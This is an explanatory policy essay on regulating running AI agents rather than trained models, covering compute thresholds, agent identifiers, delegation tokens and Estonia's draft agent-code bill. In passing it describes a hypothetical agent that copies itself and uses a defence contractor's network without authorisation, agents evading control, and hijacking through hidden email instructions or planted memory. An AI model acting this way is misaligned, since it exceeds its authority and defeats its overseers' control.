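# Proposals to make AI agents rather than models the unit of regulation

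## What a running agent consists of and what model-based rules leave out

An AI agent is an AI model running with instructions, memory and tools so that it can act towards a goal with limited human oversight. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and process documents, and consumers can use them to shop. Several AI laws attach their duties to the trained model, and which models count often depends on how much computing power went into training them. But an agent can change a great deal after training ends, so scholars and legislators have proposed laws that would identify, register or license the running agent, or make someone answerable for it. These proposals concern the unit of regulation, which is the thing to which a legal duty, register entry or licence attaches.

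The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries back, distinguishes AI models from the systems built around them. It classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. An agent is a system whose extra software lets the model act. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe agents as systems that independently take actions to pursue complex goals with limited human oversight. The OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, adds that agents adapt to changing inputs and contexts. Neither definition specifies how much of an agent can change before it counts as a different one.

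### The parts of an agent

A hypothetical manufacturer uses an agent to do its purchasing. A software firm (the provider) supplies the agent, and another company (the developer) trained the model it runs on. The manufacturer is the deployer because it puts the agent to use, and the principal because the agent acts on its behalf. On 1 March the agent starts work with an empty memory and five tools, which let it read the stock database, search sellers' catalogues, look up contracts, send email and draft orders for a manager to approve.

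The core of the agent is the model, which is made up of weights, the numbers fixed by training. The weights alone contain no record of the manufacturer. Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phronix* that a model samples a new answer on every call and keeps nothing beyond what the caller puts back into the prompt. For the agent to take account on Tuesday of a delivery that came late on Monday, software must put that fact into the prompt. Software must also supply the agent's instructions, the standing text in which the provider and the manufacturer set out what the agent is for and what it may not do, such as spend more than $20,000 without approval.

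A model also produces only text or other output and cannot place an order by itself. To act, it calls tools, which are pieces of code, such as a database query or an email function, that do the same thing each time. A tool gives an agent both the ability and the permission to act. Without a payment tool, for example, an agent can only recommend that someone else spend money. Gardhouse and colleagues note that many tools come from third parties who supply neither the model nor the agent.

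A loop turns these pieces into an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop of three steps in which the system plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools, and observes the outcome, then repeats. The study does not count a system without this loop as an agent. It also divides the surrounding software into a "harness" that runs the loop and a "scaffold" that supplies tools, memory and other modules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" more simply, for the tools and all the code that joins them to the model. Scaffolding can also restrict what the agent does. It may stop the loop until a manager approves an order, and it can block a tool call that the agent has no permission to make.

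The memory and skill store holds notes, lessons and scripts that the agent saves and reuses without changing the weights. A note might record that one seller quotes prices before tax. A skill is a longer document that explains how to do a type of task, including which tools to use, in what order, and what to check before moving on. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, the scaffolding selects which notes and skills to load at each step, and a lesson it doesn't load has no effect on that step. People still write the skills for most agents. Devarajan and colleagues built software that lets an agent turn its own runs into skills and tools. It admits a new tool only if the code compiles and doesn't duplicate anything in the store. Cheaper models solved many more coding tasks with this software.

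By 1 September the purchasing agent has saved 400 lessons and written 60 scripts, including one that compares freight quotes and another that chases late deliveries. The manufacturer has also given it a tool that places orders below a set value without involving a manager and another that pays invoices. The model's weights are the same as on 1 March. On 2 September the provider replaces the model with a newer one, which changes the weights but leaves the lessons, scripts, tools and instructions as they were.

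It is normal for an agent to develop in this way. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews several years of agent research and describes how developers first treated capability as a property of the weights, then of the prompt, and increasingly of the infrastructure in which the model runs. In the paper's example, a coding agent gains a project memory, written conventions and standard tool interfaces, while "the base model may remain unchanged". Weights still matter in this account, even in the systems with the most infrastructure.

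It can also be unclear how many agents a company has. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own context and task. At the end of a quarter, the manufacturer might run six instances of its purchasing agent at once, all drawing on the same 400 lessons. An instance may also be able to start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on running the same skills under different models and harnesses, notes that some harnesses can start independent sub-agents that work in parallel, while others only work through steps in sequence. Depending on whether instances and sub-agents are counted separately, the manufacturer could have one purchasing agent, six, or several dozen.

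*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the same puzzle with a story. A household's AI agent copies itself seventeen times to fix a slow internet connection, recruits agents built on other companies' models, and uses a defence contractor's network without authorisation. By the time investigators call, some of the agents no longer exist. The original and its copies might count as one agent, because they began identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. Counting by hardware does not help, because a single conversation with a model can move between chips in different parts of the world.

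### What a training threshold picks out

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a useful example because other states have followed it, including New York and Illinois (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

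California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications the developer applies". Suppose the purchasing agent's first model fell just short of that figure. It still falls short on 1 September, because the 400 lessons are text, the 60 scripts are code and the two new tools are connections to other software, and none of them is training that the developer carried out. Running the agent all summer also used computing power, but not to train the model. The replacement model that arrives on 2 September has its own total, which may exceed the threshold. If it does, the agent would run on a frontier model for the first time,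 even though its memory, tools and instructions did not change that day.

The weight-scope gap is shorthand for what a model-based rule misses when its scope depends on the trained model but the capability comes from memory, tools or scaffolding. An agent's ability to pay an invoice falls in the gap because it comes from a tool. The ability to write a convincing false invoice does not if the model already had it when training ended, since it then lies in the weights. How much capability comes from outside the weights is an empirical question that the definition does not settle.

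This gap is separate from another common complaint about thresholds, which concerns where a model is used. *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) recounts that when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader frontier AI bill in 2024, he objected that its strict requirements depended on a model's size and took too little account of whether it was being used in a high-risk setting. His objection would apply even to an agent that never saved any lessons.

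SB 53's threshold determines which models and developers the law covers, but the developers' duties extend beyond the weights and well into deployment. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to a third party for combination with other software, as happens when a provider builds an agent on it. A developer must publish a transparency report with each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, giving its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

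Some of the dangers the Act lists are dangers posed by agents, though the Act does not call them that. They include a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be theft or extortion if a human did it, and a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

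Most of this, however, has little bearing on the purchasing agent. Under the Act, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An agent that pays $80,000 of false invoices causes far less harm than that. The duties also fall on the developer, which may never have seen the lessons or scripts involved. Neither the provider nor the manufacturer has any of these duties unless it trains frontier models itself. Even after a catastrophe, the cause could be disputed, because the Act excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. Settling the dispute would mean separating the contribution of the weights from that of a script the agent wrote in July.

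Gardhouse and colleagues read the California and New York laws as moving the trigger for heavier duties from the technical artefact to the developer, which means missing capable agents from smaller companies. They are right about the revenue test, but whether the California law applies at all still depends first on how much compute was used to train the model. The Act's own review is unlikely to change this soon. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to any definition of an agent.

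### The units a law could choose

A legislature that wanted to regulate the purchasing agent could base its rule on any of five things, which differ in how they change over the agent's first six months.

| Unit | What it picks out in the example | 1 March to 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights that the developer trained | No change until the swap on 2 September |
| System | The provider's product, with model, scaffolding and interface | New version on 2 September; the lessons and added tools may or may not belong to the product |
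| Agent | This purchasing agent, with its own instructions, lessons, scripts and tools | Changes with almost every task, and again with the swap |
| Use | Buying goods with the manufacturer's money | Widens when the agent gains the power to pay; the swap makes no difference |
| Company | The developer, the provider or the manufacturer | No change, unless the new model comes from another developer |

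A law can combine units of regulation, as California does with model and company. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act takes the AI system as its main unit and has a separate category for general-purpose models. The choice of unit also determines what a rule covers besides agents. Unless it made exceptions, a rule about use would cover human buyers and ordering programs written twenty years ago as well as agents, while a rule about companies could avoid counting agents.

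*Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on legal definitions of agentic AI, argues that tool access, data permissions and the design of the loop determine how risky a deployment is, and that existing definitions don't cover those decisions. By that measure, the purchasing agent became riskier when it received the payment tool. That change could trigger obligations under a rule for agents or for uses, but not under a rule for models.

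### Identifying, registering, licensing and holding answerable

Choosing the agent as the unit of regulation doesn't settle what the law should do with it. Identifying an agent means making it possible to tell which agent acted, usually through a code or credential attached to the action. A seller who receives an order for 9,000 bearings could then check that it came from the manufacturer's agent rather than an impostor. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two depths of identity. Thin identity ties an action to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity picks out the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. The manufacturer's name on the order provides thin identity, but it doesn't show which of six instances placed the order or whether they count as one agent.

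Registration puts an entry about the agent on a list kept by a public or private body. An agent can have an identifier without any such list, and sellers may not consult a list even if there is one. The entry describes the agent as of the date it was filed, so it can go out of date. An entry filed for the purchasing agent on 1 March might name five tools and a model version, and both would be wrong by 2 September unless somebody had a duty to correct them.

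A licence is permission to act, which an authority can refuse or take away. A scheme called a register can also be a licence in practice. In September 2026 California passed a law creating an AI Auditor Registry, and Xinhua reports that from 1 January 2029 only auditors on the registry may carry out the audits the law covers. A register of agents would likewise become a licensing scheme if sellers or payment firms had to turn away unregistered agents.

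Making someone answerable means deciding who must pay, or put things right, when the agent does harm. A law can do this without requiring identifiers, registration or licences. For example, a statute could make the manufacturer liable for every order its agent places, and a seller who had the manufacturer's email would need no register to bring a claim. An agent could also have an identifier, a register entry and a licence while the law left it unclear whether the manufacturer, the provider or the developer pays for the false invoices.

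Writers also disagree about whether the party held responsible must be a person or a company. Arbel and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jack Balkin for the view that the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings. They think this will be insufficient once agents run for long periods with little supervision, and that law will have to place duties, licences and liabilities on AIs themselves. They argue that a competent agent, conscious or not, will avoid harmful conduct if the sanction gets in the way of its goals. But a sanction on the wrong agent deters nothing, so holding an AI itself answerable requires thick identity, while a claim against the manufacturer requires only thin identity. Suppose a regulator decides in September to suspend the purchasing agent for a payment it made in August. The model that produced the payment is gone, but the lessons that informed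 it are still in use, so the regulator has to specify which of these the order suspends.

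## Identifiers for running agents: Chan and colleagues' proposal and the standards work that followed

A manufacturer that hands its purchasing to an AI agent can't watch every step, just as someone who relies on an employee or a lawyer can't. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and the common law of agency contains centuries of rules for handling it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies both the economic theory and the law to AI agents. Kolt's main example is a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000.

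The user in this example knows less about the agent than they need to. Before delegating a specialised business task, they may be unable to tell whether a general-purpose agent can handle it. Afterwards, they may find it hard to establish whether the agent did the job well or ethically. Human agents have a legal duty to tell their principals facts that they know, or should know, the principals would want. To apply that duty to an AI agent, a court would need a way to decide what the agent "knows", which Kolt regards as an open scientific question.

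The instruction also leaves a lot to the agent's discretion, since it doesn't specify the platform, the customers or acceptable sales methods. Agency law expects a human agent to fill such gaps reasonably, and sometimes to ask the principal. Loyalty is a separate problem. Human agents mostly fail their principals out of self-interest, and Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence of self-interest in AI agents. But for-profit companies build AI agents, and an agent may, for example, pass on a user's confidential information for training new models. An agent can also delegate work to sub-agents, which raises the same questions between them.

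Even the principal can be hard to identify. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, describes a test from the legal scholar Anat Lior based on who is involved, who supervises, and who can directly control what the agent does. For example, a manufacturer supervises its purchasing agent, but the provider can change overnight how the agent works.

Employers usually respond to these problems with pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people can't interpret. Much of what Kolt proposes therefore depends on being able to find out what agents did and for whom. Without that information, policymakers can't deal with agents that collude on prices, and courts can't trace the cause of a loss. AI agents are easier to track than human ones in this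 respect, because software can record their actions automatically.

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues, including Kolt, define visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. They assess three ways of getting it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They focus on agents already in use because tests before release miss what users and deployers add later, such as fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding. The same weight-scope gap therefore affects testers as well as legislators. Monitoring and logs also depend on identifiers to some extent, since a log is of little use to an investigator who can't tell which agent's actions it records.

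### What the identifier attaches to

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed design. Each ID in this design has an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to a single instance of an AI system. The attributes can be any information that would help someone decide whether and how to deal with that instance. Chan and colleagues compare an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up both its maintenance history and information about all 747s.

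Chan and colleagues chose to identify instances because two copies of the same system can behave very differently. One may have different instructions, an attacker may have hijacked it, or it may have malfunctioned. Information attached to the whole system would have to hold for every user, whatever they had typed. Existing credentials don't identify instances either. An API token, the code that lets a program use an online service, usually identifies a user or a device, and it can't show that the agent spamming one website is the same one overloading another.

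For most of the paper, Chan and colleagues treat an instance as roughly a chat session, made up of a user and a history of interaction. They acknowledge that this working definition leaves out memory. The later *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes memory in its definition, along with the tools available to the instance.

The purchasing agent's six instances at the end of the quarter would have six identifiers but share one memory of saved lessons. If a dishonest seller gets the third instance to save a false lesson on Monday, the other five may act on it on Tuesday. A buyer or seller looking up the fifth instance's record would then want to know what happened to the third. The 2024 design links an instance to those that created it and those it created, but instances can share a memory without being related in either way.

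The paper also has rules for when an ID should change. Each ID has a system part and an instance part, and the system part changes when the underlying model does. A fine-tuned system gets a new system part with a link to the old one. An instance that a user saves and reloads keeps its ID, because its past incidents are still relevant. If a user asks for a second answer and then continues both conversations, each branch gets its own ID. An agent that combines several instances also gets a new ID.

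Under these rules, the purchasing agent's system identifier would change with the model swap on 2 September. The rules don't cover an agent that gains a payment tool or saves a lesson. Those changes would appear only if someone recorded them in the attributes.

### What it contains, who issues it and who checks it

The attributes could include past incidents, test results, the agent's standing instructions, its external memory, and links to other instances. For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest only a system card (the developer's or provider's description of the system), a database of incidents involving that system, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants. Only these IDs are specific to the instance. In the paper's example, a user's agent starts several sub-agents to make scam phone calls, and the police could follow the IDs from a sub-agent back to the original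 agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that investigators could probably do this by tracing internet addresses too, and that IDs might only save them time.

The organisation that runs the system for users, which Chan and colleagues call the deployer, would issue the ID. In the purchasing example, this is the provider. People who run agents on their own computers have no such organisation. Chan and colleagues leave the details of that case to future work, but suggest something like Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections.

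Anyone dealing with the agent could check the ID, including online services, other agents and, with more restricted access, auditors and regulators. The checker needs to know that the issuer created the ID, that the issuer is who it claims to be, and that the ID belongs to the instance in question. Encrypted connections, digital signatures and methods for binding a record to an output can in principle confirm this. The checker also has to trust the issuer, but Chan and colleagues set aside whether the issuer is trustworthy and whether the attributes are accurate. An issuer can sign a false statement by mistake. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

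Chan and colleagues don't expect agents' users to do all this voluntarily, so they suggest how others could push users towards it. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent makes a large transfer. Online services could slow down agents without one, and large companies could refuse to deal with them. The model is HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, which became normal without central enforcement after browsers began warning people about sites that lacked it. Chan and colleagues want only limited experiments at first, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and think services should still admit agents without IDs.

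The comparison with HTTPS is imperfect because a browser only has to check whether a website's certificate is valid, whereas a seller's software would have to decide what in an agent's record justifies refusing an order. The paper acknowledges that this remains unclear.

### One order, from signature to revocation

An identifier doesn't show that an agent has permission to do anything. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds proof of permission by building on two standards most internet users have used. OAuth 2.0 lets people give an app permission to do things like read their calendar, and OpenID Connect lets them sign in to one site with an account from another. An order from the purchasing agent might work as follows.

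At 9:00 a purchasing manager signs in to the manufacturer's identity provider, the service that verifies who its staff are. It issues a user ID token, a signed file confirming the manager's identity. The manager registers the agent with the same service, and the agent receives an agent-ID token containing a unique identifier and possibly a description of what it can do. The manager then signs a delegation token, the new element in the design, which allows the agent to buy bearings from two named sellers, for up to $20,000, until 17:00. The delegation token contains a hash of each of the other tokens, a short string computed from the token's contents, so that nobody can swap in a different user or agent record. It also gives sellers one web address for checking whether the manager has withdrawn the authority and another for logging what the agent does.

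At 11:00 the agent orders 9,000 bearings at $1.80 each and presents its tokens. The seller's software verifies the signatures, checks that the hashes match, confirms the authority is still in force, and compares the $16,200 total with the limit. It accepts the order and records it in the log. If the agent had tried to buy a forklift, the software would have refused, regardless of the agent's explanation.

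At 14:00 the manager sees something odd in the log and revokes the token. Any seller who checks the token after that will refuse the agent's next order. The bearings are still on their way, because revoking the token doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Chan and colleagues (2025) treat reversing an agent's actions as a separate piece of infrastructure. The lessons that led to the odd order also remain in the agent's memory, so the agent may repeat it if the manager signs a new token the next morning.

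Sellers also can't always enforce the $20,000 limit on their own. If the agent placed a $5,000 order with the second seller, it would exceed its limit by $1,200, but neither seller could tell from its own orders. The sellers would have to consult a shared log, or a payment service would have to track the agent's total spending.

South and colleagues want limits on tools, data and other resources to be written in a structured form that ordinary software can enforce. Plain language is easier for managers to write, but a model may misinterpret a phrase like "sensitive data", and an attacker may persuade it to ignore an instruction. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate plain instructions into formal rules, which the manager then reviews. They acknowledge that people can miss errors in the translation, and that people who get too many approval requests start accepting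 them without reading.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the sign-in standard, gives an example of such a token. The token describes an email assistant running on GPT-4, with fields for the version, provider, instance, user and purpose. It lists reading email, drafting email and viewing a calendar under "capabilities", and it expires after 24 hours. These capabilities are permissions and don't indicate how well the assistant writes email or what else its model could do with different tools.

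### What a valid credential proves

The seller of the bearings might have several questions about the purchasing agent, and the credential answers only some of them.

| What the seller wants to know | Whether a valid credential settles it |
|---|---|
| Did the manufacturer's manager authorise this agent? | Yes, unless someone stole the manager's account or keys |
| Is this order within the agent's authority? | Yes, for limits that the token contains and the seller can check |
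| Is the authority still in force? | Yes, if the seller checks for revocation at the time |
| What tools, memory and model does the agent have now? | No; at most it gives what someone recorded earlier |
| Has a hidden instruction in an email hijacked the agent? | No |
| Will the agent behave safely? | No |
| Who pays if the order turns out to be a mistake? | No, though it may be useful evidence |

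A credential of this kind proves origin and authority, providing what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. The hashes do not protect against changes in the agent itself. If the provider adds a payment tool and nobody updates the agent-ID token, the hash still matches because the file has not changed.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) tries to close part of this gap, noting that ordinary key-based checks guarantee neither who is physically operating an agent nor that its code is intact. It proposes using the program itself as the agent's identity. A biometric check verifies the operator, and a cryptographic proof shows that the approved program is the one that ran. The developers built a working prototype. Their scheme would expose a substituted program, but an approved program can still make a bad purchase. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources,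 that because a model's answers vary, verifying an agent's identity can't guarantee how it will behave.

As an alternative, Chan and colleagues consider certifying an agent's abilities and behaviour, including the tools it can access, how much autonomy it has, how it handles sensitive information, and what it can do after changes made since training. The last comes closest to filling the weight-scope gap but is one of the hardest to certify. An auditor would probably have to analyse the agent's activity logs, and nobody has settled how to do that without compromising the user's privacy. Claims about future behaviour may also go out of date as the agent keeps running.

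The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them, and one study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than sites without its certificate. A poor certificate for agents could have the same effect, by attracting those that most need to look safe.

A credential also does not settle legal responsibility. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not whether anyone validly granted that authority or who is responsible for the result. For instance, the manager who signed the token might have had no authority to spend $20,000 of the company's money.

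Existing law can often deal with this. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company may be bound by what an agent does if an outsider could reasonably believe the company had authorised it. South and colleagues think verifiable delegation would make courts less dependent on appearances. They also discuss a case in which Air Canada denied liability for wrong information from its chatbot and lost. The customer needed no agent credential because the chatbot was on the airline's own website. Credentials are more useful when an agent on someone else's site claims to represent a company that isn't there to confirm it.

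### The state of the standards

Companies can already build much of the 9:00 to 14:00 sequence with existing tools if only one agent is involved. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth 2.0 handles a single step of delegation well, from a person to an agent, but it can't track authority through a chain, as when the purchasing agent starts a sub-agent that hires another company's agent to arrange freight. Each step should narrow the authority, so that the freight agent can't spend the bearings budget. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying this narrowing across several steps.

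Other standards cover different parts of the problem. SPIFFE, which gives short-lived credentials to running software, is mature, but it confirms only that a trusted process is running, not what it will do next. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, leaves out identity by design. The Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents find and communicate with one another, leaves most decisions about identity and permission to other standards.

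In the United States, the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still at an early stage when Otsuka and colleagues published their survey in late April 2026. NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper with five areas of focus but no guidance on implementation. Another NIST unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. The survey found no federal law on AI identity.

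Industry has started building tools to identify agents without waiting for NIST. In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues cited an updated version of OAuth and products such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID as parts of an increasingly capable set of such tools. But the products may not be compatible. In April, Otsuka and colleagues had found vendors using different credential formats and delegation rules, which is a serious problem for an identifier meant to work wherever an agent goes.

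### The privacy objection

Chan and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that agent IDs could also be used to track users. Services could record the IDs they encounter, much as cookies let companies track people across websites, and a long-running personal agent would reveal a great deal about its user's preferences. Times and details in an incident report could reveal who the user is. The provider's database linking IDs to accounts could leak, or a government could demand it. Services might also rank users by their agents' records and unfairly exclude some of them. If most services came to expect IDs, people might have little choice but to accept these risks. The 2025 paper adds that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment.

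Their main reply is that linking an agent to a person doesn't require publishing the person's name. A seller might learn only that some real person is responsible for the agent, while a trusted intermediary holds the name and releases it for legal action. Internet service providers already do something similar when they give customer information to criminal investigators. Chan and colleagues also accept that binding agents to legal identities won't be appropriate everywhere, which fits the preference in the earlier paper for starting with high-stakes uses. Under this approach, an agent that makes large payments would need an ID, while one that looks up train times probably wouldn't.

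The delegation design has its own privacy problem, because the identity provider is involved each time an agent signs in to a service and can build up a picture of what the agent does. South and colleagues suggest giving the agent a different pseudonym for each service, or using credentials that reveal only the facts that service needs. Both would make it harder for services to combine what they know about a customer.

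But pseudonyms would also remove one of the main advantages that Chan and colleagues claim for IDs over API tokens, which is that several services can recognise the same malfunctioning agent. If the purchasing agent had a different name at each seller, two sellers who received false invoices from it could not tell that they were dealing with the same agent. Someone could keep a list linking each agent's pseudonyms and open it only with a court's approval. That would help investigators but would not warn sellers before they accept an order, and the list would be an obvious target for hackers and overreaching governments.

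## Estonia's bill for an agent code

Estonia's government wants a state register to link AI agents to people. In the designs described so far, by contrast, the company that runs an agent issues its identifier, and a private intermediary may keep the user's name. On 17 June 2026 the government announced that Estonia would be the first country to create official digital identities for AI agents, or "AI ID codes". Eesti.ai, an advisory board that Prime Minister Kristen Michal had set up, proposed the codes, and Michal backed the proposal at the board's second meeting.

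An AI assistant that logs in to a bank or tax office with its owner's account can do everything there that the owner can. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) promises that owners would be able to give an agent narrower powers. An agent might only be able to view data, prepare a document or draw up a payment, or it might have a spending limit. Private individuals, companies and other organisations could use such agents, and the agents' actions could be verified and audited.

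Michal also wanted it to be clear who is "ultimately responsible" for an agent's actions. But he gave no start date and did not explain how the system would assign responsibility, according to Emerging Europe's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs*. In most countries, the person or company that deploys a software tool is already responsible for what it does, so the open question was whether giving an agent its own identity would change that.

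Michal called the new identity an "AI personal identification code" in a social media post reproduced in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). Some commentators took the comparison with people much further. Bloomberg ran a headline about Estonia granting legal rights to AI bots, and a former Estonian minister wrote of the world's first official non-human member of society. In *Built for Delegation* (2026), Luukas Ilves, a former government chief information officer giving his personal view, replied that nearly all the coverage had missed what Estonia was building. By his account, Estonia wanted to let software use a system through which its residents already act for one another.

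### The summer design

Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, the *isikukood*. Banks, pharmacies, schools and state registries all file their records under it, so when their computer systems exchange data, the code identifies whom the data concerns. The code isn't secret, and it appears on invoices and class lists. Ilves calls it an address rather than a lock, because to log in or sign a document, a resident also needs a PIN and either an ID card or one of two phone-based equivalents, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID.

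Estonians use these codes to delegate tasks. An accountant who files a company's tax return logs in with their own code, and the tax board's system checks what the company has allowed that person to do. Ilves found at least 191 permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. Each permission, or mandate, records who grants the authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. Software can't be named as the recipient because it has no code. An agent doing the accountant's job therefore has to log in as its owner, and the tax board can't tell the agent from the owner.

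The agent code would fill that gap. In the design Ilves describes, a person requests a second code in the same format as their own, probably beginning with 9 so that nobody mistakes it for a human's. A separate register links the new code to its owner. The owner could grant the code a mandate to view income data and prepare a tax return, but not to submit it. If the agent tried to submit the return, the tax board's system would reject it because the code lacked permission.

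Ilves describes the code as a "digital twin" of the owner, which one agent or many could use, so it would not identify any particular agent. Taavi Kotka, another former government chief information officer, likewise argues in an article Ilves cites that a person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a single day, and needs one separate identity to entrust to all of them. The owner could replace the software without requesting a new code. Chan and colleagues' design does almost the opposite, giving each running instance its own identifier.

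### The October draft

Liina Vahtras took charge of the plan as Minister of Economy and Industry. Vahtras had previously run e-Residency, the programme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity for tasks such as managing a company online. In early September, *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026) had called for closing an "accountability gap" before companies come to depend on agents.

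A draft bill existed by October, and the ministry gave other parts of government 12 days to comment on it. On 19 October, the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости reported in *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) that practitioners, lawyers and state bodies had already criticised the draft, while the other ministries were keeping quiet.

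Estonia's bill would let a person register an additional "agent code" to distinguish their own actions from those of an AI agent acting for them. A shared register would link the code to the person, so that authorities could look up on whose behalf an agent was acting. This account comes from Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by Estonia's public broadcaster.

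Vahtras's own examples suggest that others besides the authorities would need to check an agent's code. In one, an agent searches websites for a cheaper flight, buys the ticket and picks a seat, using credit card details its owner has given it. Vahtras sees this as a security risk and a reason for the state to regulate agents. But the seller is an airline, which may be in another country. Unless the airline's website asks for the agent code and can check it, the agent will buy the ticket with the card as before.

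The draft was also narrower than the original plan, which would have let both individuals and companies register several agents each. At first, only private individuals will be able to register an agent, and only one each. The government will see how this works before deciding what to do next.

Leaving out companies is the bigger of these two cuts. The manufacturer in the earlier example could not register its purchasing agent. Its purchasing manager could register an agent as a private individual, but the register would then link the company's orders to the manager personally. The omission is striking because Vahtras's essay was about agents in business and Estonia's existing mandates already cover company accounts and tax returns.

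The effect of limiting each person to one agent depends on what the code stands for. If it works like Ilves's digital twin, a resident could run a flight-booking agent and a tax agent behind the same code, so the limit would make little difference. But the code would then be less useful for tracing mistakes. An authority that looked it up after a faulty tax filing would learn whose software made the filing, but not which agent was at fault. If the limit applies to the software instead, officials will need a way to decide when two programs count as one agent, and whether an agent is still the one the resident registered after its model is replaced.

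Published accounts of the draft describe an entry made up of a code and its link to a person. None mentions a field for the agent's model, memory or tools, or a duty to report changes to them. That fits the summer design, in which owners could change the software freely. The entry would therefore rarely go out of date. It would still be correct if the flight-booking agent gained access to its owner's bank account, or if the provider replaced the agent's model. But an official looking up the code would learn nothing about what the agent can do, so the weight-scope gap would remain as wide as before.

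### Cybernetica's objections

The most detailed public criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments to the ministry, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, and warned that it could be dangerous if adopted unchanged. Cybernetica advised the other ministries not to approve it. According to Daily Baltic, none of them had approved it by the 12-day deadline, and the only government body that had was the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. This suggests that the draft had little active support within the government, although missing the deadline is not the same as rejecting the bill.

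Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told the broadcaster that registering an agent does not make it secure. He said the agent also needs a way to prove that it is the registered one and a way to sign, both as strong as an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. Ilves described the personal code as an address that anyone may know. If an agent code works the same way, anyone can type it in, and a bank that receives it has no proof that the message came from the right agent.

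Ansper also warned that the scheme could make things worse if agents had weaker security than people and their owners gave them broad authority. Suppose the Tallinn resident lets an agent manage a bank account, and the agent logs in with a secret key saved in a file on a laptop. Today, a thief would need the resident's card or phone as well as the PIN to empty the account. With the agent in place, a copy of the file would be enough, even though the resident's ID card would be as secure as before.

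Whether this makes the resident less safe overall depends on what they would have done otherwise. A resident who already gives an agent their passwords and card details might be better off with a separate credential they can cancel, even a fairly weak one. But an official code might persuade someone to give an agent access to their bank account when they otherwise never would have, and that person would be worse off. In both cases the security comes from the credential and the limits on it, which the register doesn't supply.

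Vahtras replied that the codes would not give AI agents identities of their own, but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This addresses the fear that Estonia was creating a new kind of legal person. In Arbel and colleagues' terms, the code provides thin rather than thick identity. But the reply doesn't answer Ansper's objection, because an agent that logs in with its owner's Smart-ID instead of its code would still look like its owner.

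### From the June promise to the November bill

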